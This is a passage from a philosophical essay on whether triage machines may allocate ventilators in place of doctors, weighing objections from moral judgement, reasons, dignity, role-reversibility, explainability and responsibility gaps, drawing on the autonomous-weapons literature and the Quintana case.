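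This reasoning holds only if future patients resemble the ones in the test. New York planned for influenza, and its timed checks suited COVID-19 patients badly. A perfect record on influenza would not have revealed this problem. Testers should construct unusual cases, but they can't include cases nobody foresaw.

Showing that a machine does not share doctors' criteria is easier than showing that it does. A single pair of records that differ only in one label is enough, if every doctor on the panel considers the label irrelevant and the machine moves the patient down the queue because of it. A disagreement with one doctor proves little, since her colleagues might disagree with her too.

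Nobody can test a doctor on unforeseen cases either. Hospitals trust her with them because she shares her training and much of ordinary life with other doctors, and because she has handled surprises before. This background is evidence of how she will judge, but not proof. A machine that answers well on the same examination has less of that background, and some philosophers deny that written rules could ever replace it. The parity claim could still be true without proof, but a hospital can apply it with confidence only to the kinds of case it has tested.

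A hospital might therefore let the machine decide familiar cases and send strange ones to a doctor. This works only if the machine or someone watching it recognises a strange case when it arrives. The trained kidney models give some reason for caution, since they usually made a firm choice in the cases where people had preferred to flip a coin.

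## Does it matter that a machine has no reasons of its own?

Some philosophers would object to a triage machine even if it decided every case, including unforeseen ones, exactly as a good doctor would. They argue that a doctor ranks patients for reasons and that a machine has none. If they are right, the concern is intrinsic and doesn't depend on how well the machine decides.

The argument comes from the ethics of war. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human confirming the choice. They argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules a machine could follow, and that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. They wanted objections that would still hold if the technology improved.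 Both objections look different in a hospital, where the decision is about whom to rescue and officials have already written rules for making it.

### Moral judgement and written rules

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the objection about rules in three steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
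2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

An opponent of machine triage has to add two more:

4. Whoever decides which patient gets treatment must exercise moral judgement.
5. So a machine should not make that decision.

Purves and colleagues support step 2 by citing the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, cases will arise in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that human moral judgement depends on general principles at all. The case of the woman who arrives at hospital with her own ventilator illustrates their point. A rule that every ventilator in the building goes to the patient with the best score might work well for months before it requires staff to give hers to someone else.

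Step 1 assumes that programmers must supply the machine with its principles. Purves and colleagues rely here on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. But people also struggle to write down rules for expert play at the board game Go, and Formosa and Ryan point out in *Making Moral Machines* that programs have mastered the game anyway. Machines can likewise learn from examples of moral decisions without anyone listing the principles. The comparison is imperfect, because a Go program can learn from undisputed wins and losses, while a program that learns morality has only people's judgements to learn from, including mistaken ones.

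Step 4 is the least convincing in triage. The people who wrote New York's and Pittsburgh's protocols did their moral thinking in advance so that officers would not have to do it at the bedside. If an officer and a machine both follow such a protocol to the letter, McDowell's point counts equally against both, so it is an objection to the protocol. A human officer, unlike the machine, may well notice when the rule has gone wrong and say so. If so, the machine will make mistakes in unusual cases, but a hospital can weigh those against the mistakes the officer makes in ordinary cases.

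Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time with a weapon that has no moral judgement but errs 5% of the time. In triage, the equivalent would be a doctor who gets 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a machine that gets 50 wrong. Suppose the rule was plainly unsuitable in 10 of those 50 cases and the doctor would have seen it. Patients as a group would still do much better with the machine. Anyone who still prefers the doctor must think that how a decision is reached matters, as well as whether it is correct.

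Purves and colleagues think it does matter that a machine has no reasons of its own. They concede that a machine might make fewer factual and practical mistakes than a person, and they rest their main reply on the decider's reasons. They also insist that the claim about rules, if true, applies to every future machine. Philosophical Disquisitions accepts this but considers the claim too uncertain to persuade everyone to give up autonomous weapons. That uncertainty also makes the claim a weak basis for keeping machines out of triage.

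### Doing the right thing for the right reasons

The argument about reasons goes like this:

1. Anyone who makes a life-or-death decision ought to make it for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must have beliefs and desires, or at least be able to see some fact as counting in favour of the act.
3. A machine has no beliefs or desires and cannot see facts in this way.
4. So a machine never acts for the right reasons, even when it does exactly what those reasons support.
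5. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, even if it never makes a mistake.

Purves and colleagues do not consider this objection decisive. Using the machine could still be right if it saved enough additional lives, but the objection would continue to count against it.

They defend premise 1 with two imaginary soldiers. One hates an ethnic group and joins a just war for the chance to kill its members, but attacks only legitimate targets. The other is a sociopath who cannot appreciate moral reasons but follows the rules. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight. Since both act as a good soldier would, the unease must come from their reasons or lack of reasons. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins trace a similar concern among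 Christian writers on just war to Augustine's and Aquinas's interest in a soldier's state of mind.

Skerker and colleagues also admit that the argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, anyone who cared about motives should welcome replacing them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On this view, a concern for reasons favours human soldiers only if they are ideal.

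That conclusion depends on how bad it is to act for a wrong reason. Suppose nine triage officers in ten act from concern for patients and one acts from malice. If concern counts as +1, having no reasons as 0 and malice as −1, the officers average +0.8 and the machine scores 0. The machine scores higher only if malice counts more than nine times as heavily as concern. Someone could defend that weighting by holding that patients have a right to be free from malice but no right to concern, but then the machine's lack of concern would not be an objection to it.

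### From killing to rescue

Premise 1 is more plausible for killing than for rescuing. Killing is normally wrong, and many writers on just war think the soldier's intention can help make it permissible. Rescue normally needs no such justification. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment. Spooner's life was likewise saved even though his rescuer was a robot.

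In triage, unlike in Mill's example, someone else is left without help, and the reasons for leaving her may seem to matter. A diver might go to Spooner because of his better odds and be secretly pleased that the girl will drown. Most people would find the diver repulsive. But if the odds justify going to Spooner, the diver's pleasure does not make it wrong, and it would be absurd to tell the diver that he should therefore have let Spooner drown as well.

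Skerker and colleagues offer another argument, which applies better to killing than to triage. They hold that soldiers may kill one another because each has given up his claim not to be attacked, but only against agents who can bear duties themselves. A soldier therefore cannot pass his permission on to a machine, just as an accountant with permission to see a client's papers may not send them to another firm. By contrast, a hospital that refuses a patient an available ventilator does not need her to give up any claim, because she had a claim to fair consideration but not to that particular ventilator.

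Some people think that taking away a patient's ventilator kills him. If they are right, premise 1 has more force for reallocation than for a first allocation. Even so, Pittsburgh's extra safeguards for withdrawals do not include an inquiry into the officer's motives.

Purves and colleagues hoped to condemn autonomous weapons without also condemning driverless cars. A triage machine is a harder case for them because it routinely chooses who lives when it allocates ventilators, which a car seldom has to do. If their argument applies to any machine that makes life-or-death decisions, it applies to a triage machine.

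### Two doctors and a robot

Three hypothetical hospitals each have one free ventilator and two patients who need it. All three use Pittsburgh's table, which gives patient A 3 points and patient B 5, so A has priority. In the first hospital, Dr Hale follows the table because she cares about her patients and wants as many as possible to survive. In the second, Dr Marsh finds triage boring and follows the table because a clean record will help her win promotion. In the third, a robot follows the table.

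| Decider | Why this decider follows the table | Who gets the ventilator | If B were the hospital director's nephew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Hale | Concern for the patients | A | Probably still A |
| Dr Marsh | Hope of promotion | A | Perhaps B |
| Robot | No reasons of its own | A | Still A, unless its program takes account of relatives |

If Hale may give the ventilator to A, then surely Marsh may too. It would be strange to require Marsh to give it to B, or leave it unused, until she finds a better motive. Nor could B claim the ventilator on the grounds that Marsh was thinking about her own career. So if Marsh's decision is permissible, a triage decision can be permissible without a good motive, and the robot's lack of one does not make its decision wrong.

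A defender of premise 1 could answer that Marsh does have the right reason. She gives A the ventilator because A's score is better, and ambition only explains why she follows the scores. The robot does not have even that reason, because the score causes its choice the way a falling temperature causes a thermostat to turn on the heating. This is a good answer, but it changes the objection. The robot's fault is now that nothing in it understands why a better chance of survival counts in A's favour, not that it lacks concern for patients, which Marsh lacks too. The defender then has to explain what B loses by this, when someone who did understand would have refused her the ventilator on the same grounds. The most likely explanation is that B is owed a decision by someone who can appreciate what is at stake for her, which is a claim about respect for the patient.

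The sociopath is a closer human match for the robot than Marsh, because a patient's interests could move Marsh on another day. Purves and colleagues also point out that accepting the few sociopaths who slip into an army differs from recruiting them as a policy. A health service that put the robot in every hospital would be adopting a policy. Most people would object to a policy of hiring sociopathic doctors, and with good reason, because such doctors have many opportunities to lie to patients or neglect them unobserved. If the job were only to score patients from a table, those opportunities would disappear, and the remaining objection would be much harder to identify.

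### What motive can still change

Marsh's motive is relevant. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes an act's permissibility from its meaning, which is the significance that the agent's reasons give it for other people. He thinks an agent's reasons usually affect an act's meaning and only occasionally its permissibility. A man who visits his sick aunt because he hopes for an inheritance does nothing forbidden, but if she finds out, she will have reason to think differently about the visit and about him.

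The same applies to the ventilator. If B dies and her family learn that Hale made the decision, they may be able to accept that she took B's life seriously and still had to choose A. If they learn that Marsh made it, they may feel insulted on B's behalf, though they would have no case for reversing the decision. If the robot made it, they have no grounds for either reaction, because its choice shows neither contempt nor concern for B. Whether its neutrality is better than Marsh's indifference probably depends on the family.

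A motive also helps to predict what someone will do next, and Scanlon allows that it can bear on permissibility in this indirect way. A hospital that knew about Marsh's ambition would have reason to keep her away from triage when the director's nephew came in. This worry depends on the chance that Marsh will decide wrongly, and a hospital can test the robot for similar faults.

Sparrow, a philosopher who has written on autonomous weapons since 2007, thinks machines lack more than a motive. In *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021), he draws on Raimond Gaita to argue that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just a problem that anyone in the same situation would have to solve. He adds that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A machine has not lived such a life, so Sparrow thinks it could produce only a shallow imitation of ethics.

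Sparrow's argument fits the doctor who must decide alone at night and who will remember the patient she turned away. If she tells the family that she would make the same choice again, it matters that she is the one who has to live with it. The argument fits the triage officer less well, because New York's officer never meets the patient and the protocol is meant to produce the same answer whoever is on duty. To the extent that the protocol succeeds, it has already removed the personal element that Sparrow values. His argument may therefore be a reason to regret how hospitals plan for disasters, but it gives them little reason to prefer a human who strictly follows a protocol to a machine that does the same.

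### Reasons that belong to the people who wrote the rule

Robillard replies that Purves and colleagues have looked for the reasons in the wrong place. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he objects that they imagine something incoherent, a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. He argues that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or a human institution in physical form. In a shorter piece, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), he adds that it makes no moral difference whether a collective decision procedure runs as software or in an office building full of workers.

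New York's guidelines are a procedure of this kind. The Task Force's members, for example, objected to first come, first served for a reason about patients. A machine that followed the guidelines would apply the results of their reasoning, as an officer like Marsh would. Hospitals already accept a lottery, which has no reasons of its own, as a way to break ties. It is enough that the people who chose the lottery understood fairness.

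Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons depends on the same question. In *Robots and respect*, he grants that the strongest version of his argument succeeds only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is a tool its commanders use to kill, he thinks the charge of disrespect depends largely on convention.

For this reply to work in triage, a hospital would have to show that somebody adopted the rule for reasons about patients, and that those reasons cover the decision in question. It could do so for a decision tree that doctors and ethicists had debated branch by branch. This would be harder to show for a language model. Two of the models in the kidney study always ranked light drinkers ahead of heavy drinkers, whatever their ages, and there is no sign that anyone chose that ranking. A hospital might have a good reason to use such a model as a whole, such as that more of its patients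 survived, but it could not give the patient who lost out a reason for this ranking.

In a statement included in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who build machines meant to act ethically, hold that a machine can make ethical decisions and act on them without being a full ethical agent. They regard this as an advantage because they do not want a machine to be able to act unethically, and they want any blame to fall on the people who designed and built it. They also recommend keeping humans involved where people disagree about the ethics. Triage by chance of survival might be uncontroversial enough in some places to leave to a machine, but a rule that gives weight to age probably would not be.

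If a machine's reasons belong to its makers, the makers also have to consider what they are permitted to do through it. In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that robots are not really moral agents, so a robot ought to act as a consequentialist would. According to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book containing their chapter, they add that humans, who are moral agents, may still not be permitted to build such a robot.

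A consequentialist robot in an intensive care unit would move a ventilator to any new arrival with better odds, as long as the switch itself did no harm. No triage officer in New York or Pittsburgh may do this. A hospital may not use a machine to do what its staff may not do, even if moral prohibitions apply only to agents and the machine itself would do nothing wrong. The hospital chose the robot and knew how it would behave, so a patient who lost his ventilator would have the same complaint against the hospital as if a doctor had taken it.

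### Machines that might respond to reasons

The other reply is that premise 3 may not stay true. Formosa and Ryan use the philosopher James Moor's four levels of moral machine, which help show what would have to change. At the first level, a kettle that can burn someone only has effects that matter morally. At the second, a cash machine that always dispenses the right amount behaves honestly, but only because its designers made it so. At the third, an explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to work out what to do. Moor describes such a machine as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. At the fourth, a full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Formosa and Ryan think engineers could probably already build a simple explicit agent, such as a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and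 swerves towards the smaller number.

A triage program that weighed survival against age and explained the result in those terms would also be an explicit agent. Whether it would respond to reasons depends on what the phrase means. In the weakest sense, its choice need only change when a morally relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. A hospital could check this by altering one detail in a patient's record. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds that a military robot that sometimes makes mistakes should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it properly, an ability observers could also test.

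Skerker and colleagues think that good behaviour is not enough for a being to have duties. It must also have interests of its own, appreciate other people's rights and be able to judge when its own interests must give way. They doubt that a machine could understand the value of human life without personal projects or a sense of its own mortality. Someone who disagrees has to either explain why good behaviour is enough without these abilities or show that a machine has them. The machine's decisions could not prove that it has them, because by hypothesis they would look the same either way.

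Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, sets a different standard. He thinks a being makes a genuine moral judgement only if it can step back from its own aims and ask whether it is right to pursue them. A machine trained to copy people's moral verdicts does not do this. Neither does one trained to maximise a fixed reward, since it cannot question the reward. Sparks thinks machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it by watching them also fall short, because a machine that became sure of people's preferences would not question whether to satisfy them. He sees no reason to think a machine that makes genuine moral judgements is impossible, but he does not claim to know how to build one.

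A triage machine that met Sparks's standard could question whether patients should be ranked by their chance of survival at all, and it might conclude that they should not. Hospitals do not want their human triage officers to act on such conclusions during an emergency, and they would presumably want a machine to do so even less. A machine with reasons of its own would therefore be harder to hold to the doctor's criteria, and the parity claim depends on the machine and the doctor using the same criteria.

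Jenkins and Purves (2016) argue in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that serious difficulties arise whether or not artificial agents are conscious. If robots are not conscious, they will probably lack capacities such as empathy that people rely on in moral decisions. If they are conscious, they may have moral standing, and people would have to ask whether it is permissible to create such beings to do their bidding. In triage, a conscious machine that cared about the patients might also suffer the distress that hospitals try to spare the treating doctor, and it would have to make these choices all day.

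## What the patient is owed by whoever decides

A correct decision can still wrong someone. If an employer throws away a job application unread, the applicant has a complaint even if a careful reader would have rejected her too. Some critics of triage machines make a similar claim on behalf of patient B, who loses the last ventilator to patient A because A has the better score. They accept the score and the outcome, but think B had a right to a different kind of decider.

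That right could come from B's dignity, from a principle that anyone who judges others should be open to judgement too, or from a claim to an explanation. A matched pair of cases can test each one. Dr Hale refuses B in one hospital, a robot refuses her in another, and both use Pittsburgh's table.

### Dignity, from weapons to ventilators

Like the objection about reasons, the objection about dignity comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on unlawful killings, warned in 2013 that handing the decision to kill to a machine removes the moment when a human weighs the loss of a life. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether to take that life. Sparrow thinks that even enemies must recognise each other as persons, and that a robot cannot. All three believe that a machine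 cannot recognise the worth of the person it kills.

Other philosophers find "dignity" too vague to support this conclusion. Dieter Birnbacher doubts that an autonomous weapon harms its victim's dignity more than a pilot's bomb does, since the pilot may never see the victim either. Amanda Sharkey compared several meanings of the word and advised opponents of these weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

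A German case shows how much the meaning of dignity can vary. Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that Germany's Constitutional Court relied on human dignity in 2006 to strike down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances. The court objected that the state would be treating people as objects. But humans would have given the order and carried it out, so dignity in this sense protects people from certain acts, whoever performs them. It would rule out cutting up a healthy man for his organs, whether a doctor or a robot did it, but it does not rule out refusing B, because nobody uses her to save A.

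Asaro, Heyns and Sparrow are concerned instead with whether the decider grasps what a life is worth. Suppose New York's triage officer opens her thirtieth file at four in the morning. She reads the scores, refuses the patient and moves on without thinking about the worth of his life. If she has wronged him, hospitals wrong patients whenever a tired officer does her job correctly in this way. If she has not, he did not need her to think about his worth, and it is hard to see why he needed her to be capable of it. One could answer that this capacity would have made her stop if something had been badly wrong. That is a reason to want a human nearby to catch mistakes, but neither case in the matched pair involves a mistake.

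The objection is also weaker when applied to rescue rather than killing. The hospital refuses B because A's life matters too, and A is more likely to survive. A rule that gives equal weight to every patient's survival already treats B's life as worth as much as anyone else's.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) give the objection a medical form. They draw on the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who thought that doctors publicly promise to use their knowledge only to heal the patient, and on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas's idea that another person's suffering is a call that demands a response. They argue that an algorithm can process signs of suffering but cannot perceive them as a call. A hospital that delegates the responsibility to respond to an algorithm may violate the patient's dignity, because he has nobody to trust with his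 vulnerability.

This describes a treating doctor well, but no triage officer can make Pellegrino's promise to B, because she has to use her knowledge for A as well. In New York she never sees B. The doctor who does see B is present in both cases in the matched pair, and still has to relieve B's breathlessness and fear after the refusal. If the hospital replaced that doctor with a machine too, B would have the complaint that Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe. They also hold that a clinician who declines, without justification, to use an accurate tool that reduces errors fails in her professional responsibility.

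### A judge who could stand trial

Heyns also objected that machines lack mortality. A patient might say more bluntly that the robot will never need a ventilator. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) base a principle for courts on this kind of difference. The usual reason for keeping humans involved is that they catch errors machines miss, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect this reason to weaken as machines improve. They instead propose role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy, people who make decisions should themselves be subject to such decisions. A juror who convicts a thief could one day stand trial before other jurors, and she judges him with the thought "there but for the grace of god". They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

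Unlike the other objections so far, this one clearly distinguishes the two cases in the matched pair. Hale could catch the same disease next week and lose a ventilator under the same table, but the robot could not, however well its engineers built it. The concern is therefore intrinsic, though it may still not matter much to B.

Mortality might matter because it makes people careful. Someone who may have to live under a harsh rule is slower to accept it. But then the people who write the rule have the most important reason to be careful. The members of New York's Task Force could all end up in intensive care, so they had reason to write guidelines they could accept as patients. They had the same reason whether an officer or a robot would later apply them.

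Triage officers are also less exposed to their own decisions than jurors are. Pittsburgh's priority for people vital to the medical response could cover the officer herself. A doctor born without cystic fibrosis will never get extra points, and so a lower priority, for having it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that they ask only for a meaningful sense in which the roles could be reversed, and that any human can fall ill. That is true, but the possibility of reversal is rather abstract, and B may take little comfort from it.

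Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) argues in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is a means to further ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. If the end is to stop people from imposing on others a rule they would not accept for themselves, a hospital could pursue it directly. It could drop the priority for its own staff and ensure that everyone who approved the rule would be subject to it as a patient.

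In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) defend the principle by connecting it with mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. But a judge can shorten one thief's sentence without lengthening someone else's, whereas if Hale takes pity on B and gives her the ventilator, A goes without it despite having the better claim. Huq adds that nobody has a right to mercy, because the person who grants it is free to withhold it. B could hope for mercy only from Hale, so A is safer with the robot.

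Role-reversibility is a better reason for mortal people to control the rules of triage than for them to make every decision under those rules.

### Is there a moral right to a human decision?

European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. Huq asks whether any moral principle justifies such a right. He considers the accuracy of decisions, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the decider's reasoning, and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right.

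Many people want their day in court even if it would not change the outcome. Huq suspects that the law mainly protects defendants' freedom to choose who speaks for them, since most let a lawyer speak. Patients in New York do not address the triage officer either, so replacing the officer with a robot would not deprive them of a hearing.

Huq also doubts that human deciders always show people more respect. In a welfare office or a criminal court, a powerful stranger may go through someone's failings in public, rank her in a few minutes and even dislike her. An impersonal machine might hurt her dignity less. Huq offers this as a plausible assumption, not a finding, and the effect probably varies from person to person. A man whose drinking destroyed his liver might prefer the machine, while a woman who already feels that nobody in the hospital has noticed her might not.

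Another complaint is that a machine treats patients as statistics. In the film, the robot's figure of 11% for the girl was presumably based on what had happened to other people. But a doctor's estimate would also rest on earlier patients, as the SOFA score does. Huq sees no general objection to using group data for predictions. He is more troubled by using it to assign responsibility for something in the past, and explains why with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner is out and guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would have made the same guess.

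Triage by chance of survival relies on prediction, so evidence like the owner's can be good enough. It would not be good enough for a rule that put heavy drinkers last as a penalty. Under such a rule, B could fairly object if a machine inferred from her address that she drank heavily, because it would have inferred the same if she had never touched alcohol. She could object just as fairly to a doctor who guessed in the same way.

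Huq limits his argument to frequent decisions for which plenty of past data exist. In 2020 he saw no reason to think machine learning could make decisions with an ethical element, then or in the foreseeable future. How much age should count in triage is an ethical question. Once people have settled it, estimating who will survive is largely prediction. His argument therefore supports a robot that applies Pittsburgh's table more than one that chooses its own weights. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his position as a demand for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

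Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed on every ground, from accuracy to dignity. He thinks the law should instead foster human agency, which putting a human in the loop cannot secure by itself. For B and her family, agency would at least include understanding the refusal well enough to challenge a mistake in it.

### Reasons a family can dispute

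Suppose B's daughter asks why her mother did not get the ventilator. The hospital can tell her that B has 5 points, 3 for a SOFA score of 10 and 2 because her lung disease will probably kill her within five years, while patient A has only 3. With this explanation, the daughter can dispute the one fact that could change the result. She answers that the lung specialist gave her mother at least eight years. If he is right, B loses the 2 extra points and ties with A, and the officer then compares their age bands and may have to draw lots.

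The explanation would be the same if a robot had added up the points. If a machine reported only that B had a 31% chance of survival, her daughter would have nothing to check. But she would be no better off with a senior doctor who said that after 30 years in intensive care he could simply tell.

Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, argue that procedural fairness requires explainability when machines help allocate scarce medical resources. They agree that accuracy matters, because more patients benefit when the predictions are right. But patients also have a claim to a fair process. Unless someone can explain how a system reached its result, nobody can verify that irrelevant facts didn't affect it. This is especially troubling when a patient who is refused treatment may die.

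Their example is the allocation of livers for transplant. Most countries have long given priority to the patients most likely to die while waiting. The usual score, MELD, predicts this risk from creatinine, bilirubin and a test of blood clotting. The United Kingdom's Transplant Benefit System uses 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, and aims to give each liver to the patient in whom it will last longest. This is harder to follow, but each variable has a linear relationship with the result, so experts can still work out how much it contributed. Researchers have also built neural networks that predict death within 90 days of a transplant. Rueda and colleagues report that these are more accurate than linear models but do not show how much each variable contributed. Even if the designers leave out a patient's address, occupation and ethnicity, a combination of clinical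 variables may indirectly carry the same information.

They are replying to the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that accuracy matters more than explainability in medical AI. Doctors have long prescribed drugs such as lithium without fully understanding how they work, and London writes that opaque decisions "are commonplace in medicine". He thinks it is inconsistent to demand more of machines, especially since doing so could make some of them less accurate.

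London is right about lithium, but a patient who takes it wants to know whether it will help her, and good trials can show that. B wants to know why A should have the ventilator instead of her. She needs to know which facts counted against her and why they count, not the biology behind her score. Similarly, a doctor can explain why he gave lithium to one patient and not another even if he can't explain how it works.

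A doctor may be wrong about his own reasons. Huq thinks machine-learning tools may be roughly as opaque as human decision-makers. Emergency staff who take a frequent visitor less seriously would rarely say so, and may not know they are doing it. The demand for explanation is therefore a reason to prefer a points table to either a neural network or a doctor's hunch, but not a reason to prefer doctors in general.

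Rueda and colleagues do not rule out opaque systems altogether. They worry less when a system only decides the order in which patients get a bed and everyone eventually gets one. When some patients will go without, they want the institution to explain what it can: why it adopted the system, what precautions it took against bias, and which ethical criteria guide the allocation.

B would learn from this that more patients survive under the system, but not why it ranked her below A. A patient who loses a lottery gets no personal reason either, but she knows that nothing about her counted against her. An opaque system does count something about B against her, and nobody can tell her what it was.

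### The doctor on the screen

In March 2019, an ambulance took Ernest Quintana, a 78-year-old man with chronic lung disease, to a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. A robot rolled up to his bed in intensive care, and a doctor on its video screen told him that his lungs were failing and he would probably die within days. The doctor could recommend only comfort care, according to CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die*. Quintana was hard of hearing in one ear, and the robot could not reach the other side of the bed. Inquirer Technology's *California man learns he's dying from doctor on robot video* (2019) reports that he died on 5 March.

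Quintana's daughter Catherine told reporters that such news should come from "a human being and not a machine", according to the South China Morning Post. A human doctor did give the news, and the family objected to the medium rather than to who made the decisions. No machine decided anything, and Quintana did not lose a treatment to another patient.

A patient can also have a person explain the decision and stay with her when a person didn't make it. In the matched pair, a robot could refuse B the ventilator, and Hale could then sit down beside her, explain the refusal and stay with her. If Quintana's family were right about what he was owed, B would have received what she was owed.

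Joel Zivot, an intensive care doctor, defended breaking such news by video. He described speaking at two in the morning to a dying man's family, who were 200 miles away. He explained the camera and looked straight into the lens so that his eyes would meet theirs. He thinks the real problem is that doctors are badly trained to deliver bad news. Selinger and Caplan, in *The Problem With Doctors Communicating via Robot is Attitudes About Technology*, answer that some people would feel disrespected by even the kindest doctor on a screen. They grant that attitudes may change, but think Quintana's family had good reason to object at the time. They want hospitals to ask patients on admission whether they would accept such news by video.

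*Should a Robot Tell You You're Going to Die?* attributes much of the family's reaction to poor implementation. Headphones or captions would have helped Quintana follow what was said, and a nurse could have stood beside him. It also notes that some families wait many hours to see a doctor, and that their relative may die in the meantime.

Asking patients to consent to how they hear bad news works well, because one patient's preference rarely affects another's. It works less well for choosing who decides. If patient A wants a robot to allocate the ventilator and patient B wants a doctor, both preferences deserve a hearing, but the hospital cannot satisfy both because one decision settles both cases.

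### Indifference to rank and acquaintance

A might well prefer the machine. It has never met B, owes her family no favours and will not have to face her widower. Larrey wanted surgeons to treat the wounded without regard to rank, and a robot that cannot recognise rank seems well suited to his rule. Patients who lose out to favouritism seldom find out. If Hale gave a ventilator to a colleague's brother, A's family would probably hear only that none was free.

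Equal treatment is also a form of respect, so it is odd to treat it as opposed to dignity. B can tell herself that anyone with her score would also have been refused. Hospitals have already given up some personal contact to give patients this assurance. Anyone who thinks B must meet the person who decides about her therefore has to object to New York's human officers, who never meet their patients, as well as to robots.

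A machine can respond to a patient's social status even though it has no social ties. In tests of language models, indirect signs of a patient's background could change the ranking, and Rueda and colleagues worry about the same problem in liver allocation. A hospital has to test a machine for this, as it would have to test its staff.

Equality between groups also has more than one meaning. Huq points to studies of bail algorithms which found that the most common measures of false positives cannot all be made equal at once. The same problem can arise in triage. Suppose 50 of the 100 patients in group one would survive with a ventilator, and 20 of the 100 in group two. A system refuses ventilators to a tenth of the potential survivors in each group (5 and 2 people) and to four-fifths of the patients who would die anyway (40 and 64). By one measure the groups are treated equally, because a potential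 survivor runs the same risk of refusal in either. But 5 of the 45 patients refused in group one would have lived (11%), compared with 2 of the 66 in group two (3%). Doctors with the same error rates would produce the same inequality, so this is no reason to prefer them.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against arguing that machines should decide because humans decide badly. They think this argument leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Hospitals have deliberately excluded many of these considerations from triage, because an officer who acted on them might favour the patients she found most sympathetic. But some differences between patients should count even though the triage table does not mention them. For example, a woman who brought her own ventilator from home has good reason to feel wronged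 if a machine ignores this and treats her like everyone else in the ward.

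## Who answers for the death

If Dr Hale refuses patient B the last ventilator and B dies, B's family can ask Hale to explain her decision, and can blame her if she was careless. If a robot refused B, they may have nobody to ask or blame. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should answer for a harm, but neither the machine nor any human can appropriately do so.

### Learning machines and the loss of control

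Matthias describes the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by stating in the manual how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no buyer expects a candle to do that.

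This arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The mistake does not show bad workmanship either, since anything that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

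One of his examples is a program that researchers had developed to detect lung cancer in biopsy images, for use where no experienced pathologist was available. An expert could take responsibility by checking every diagnosis, but a clinic with such an expert would not need the program. A triage robot in a hospital with too few doctors would raise the same difficulty.

In 2007, Sparrow used the responsibility gap to argue against autonomous weapons. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* retells his example, in which an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. Its targeting works perfectly. Nobody ordered the attack or could have predicted it, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so armies should not use these weapons.

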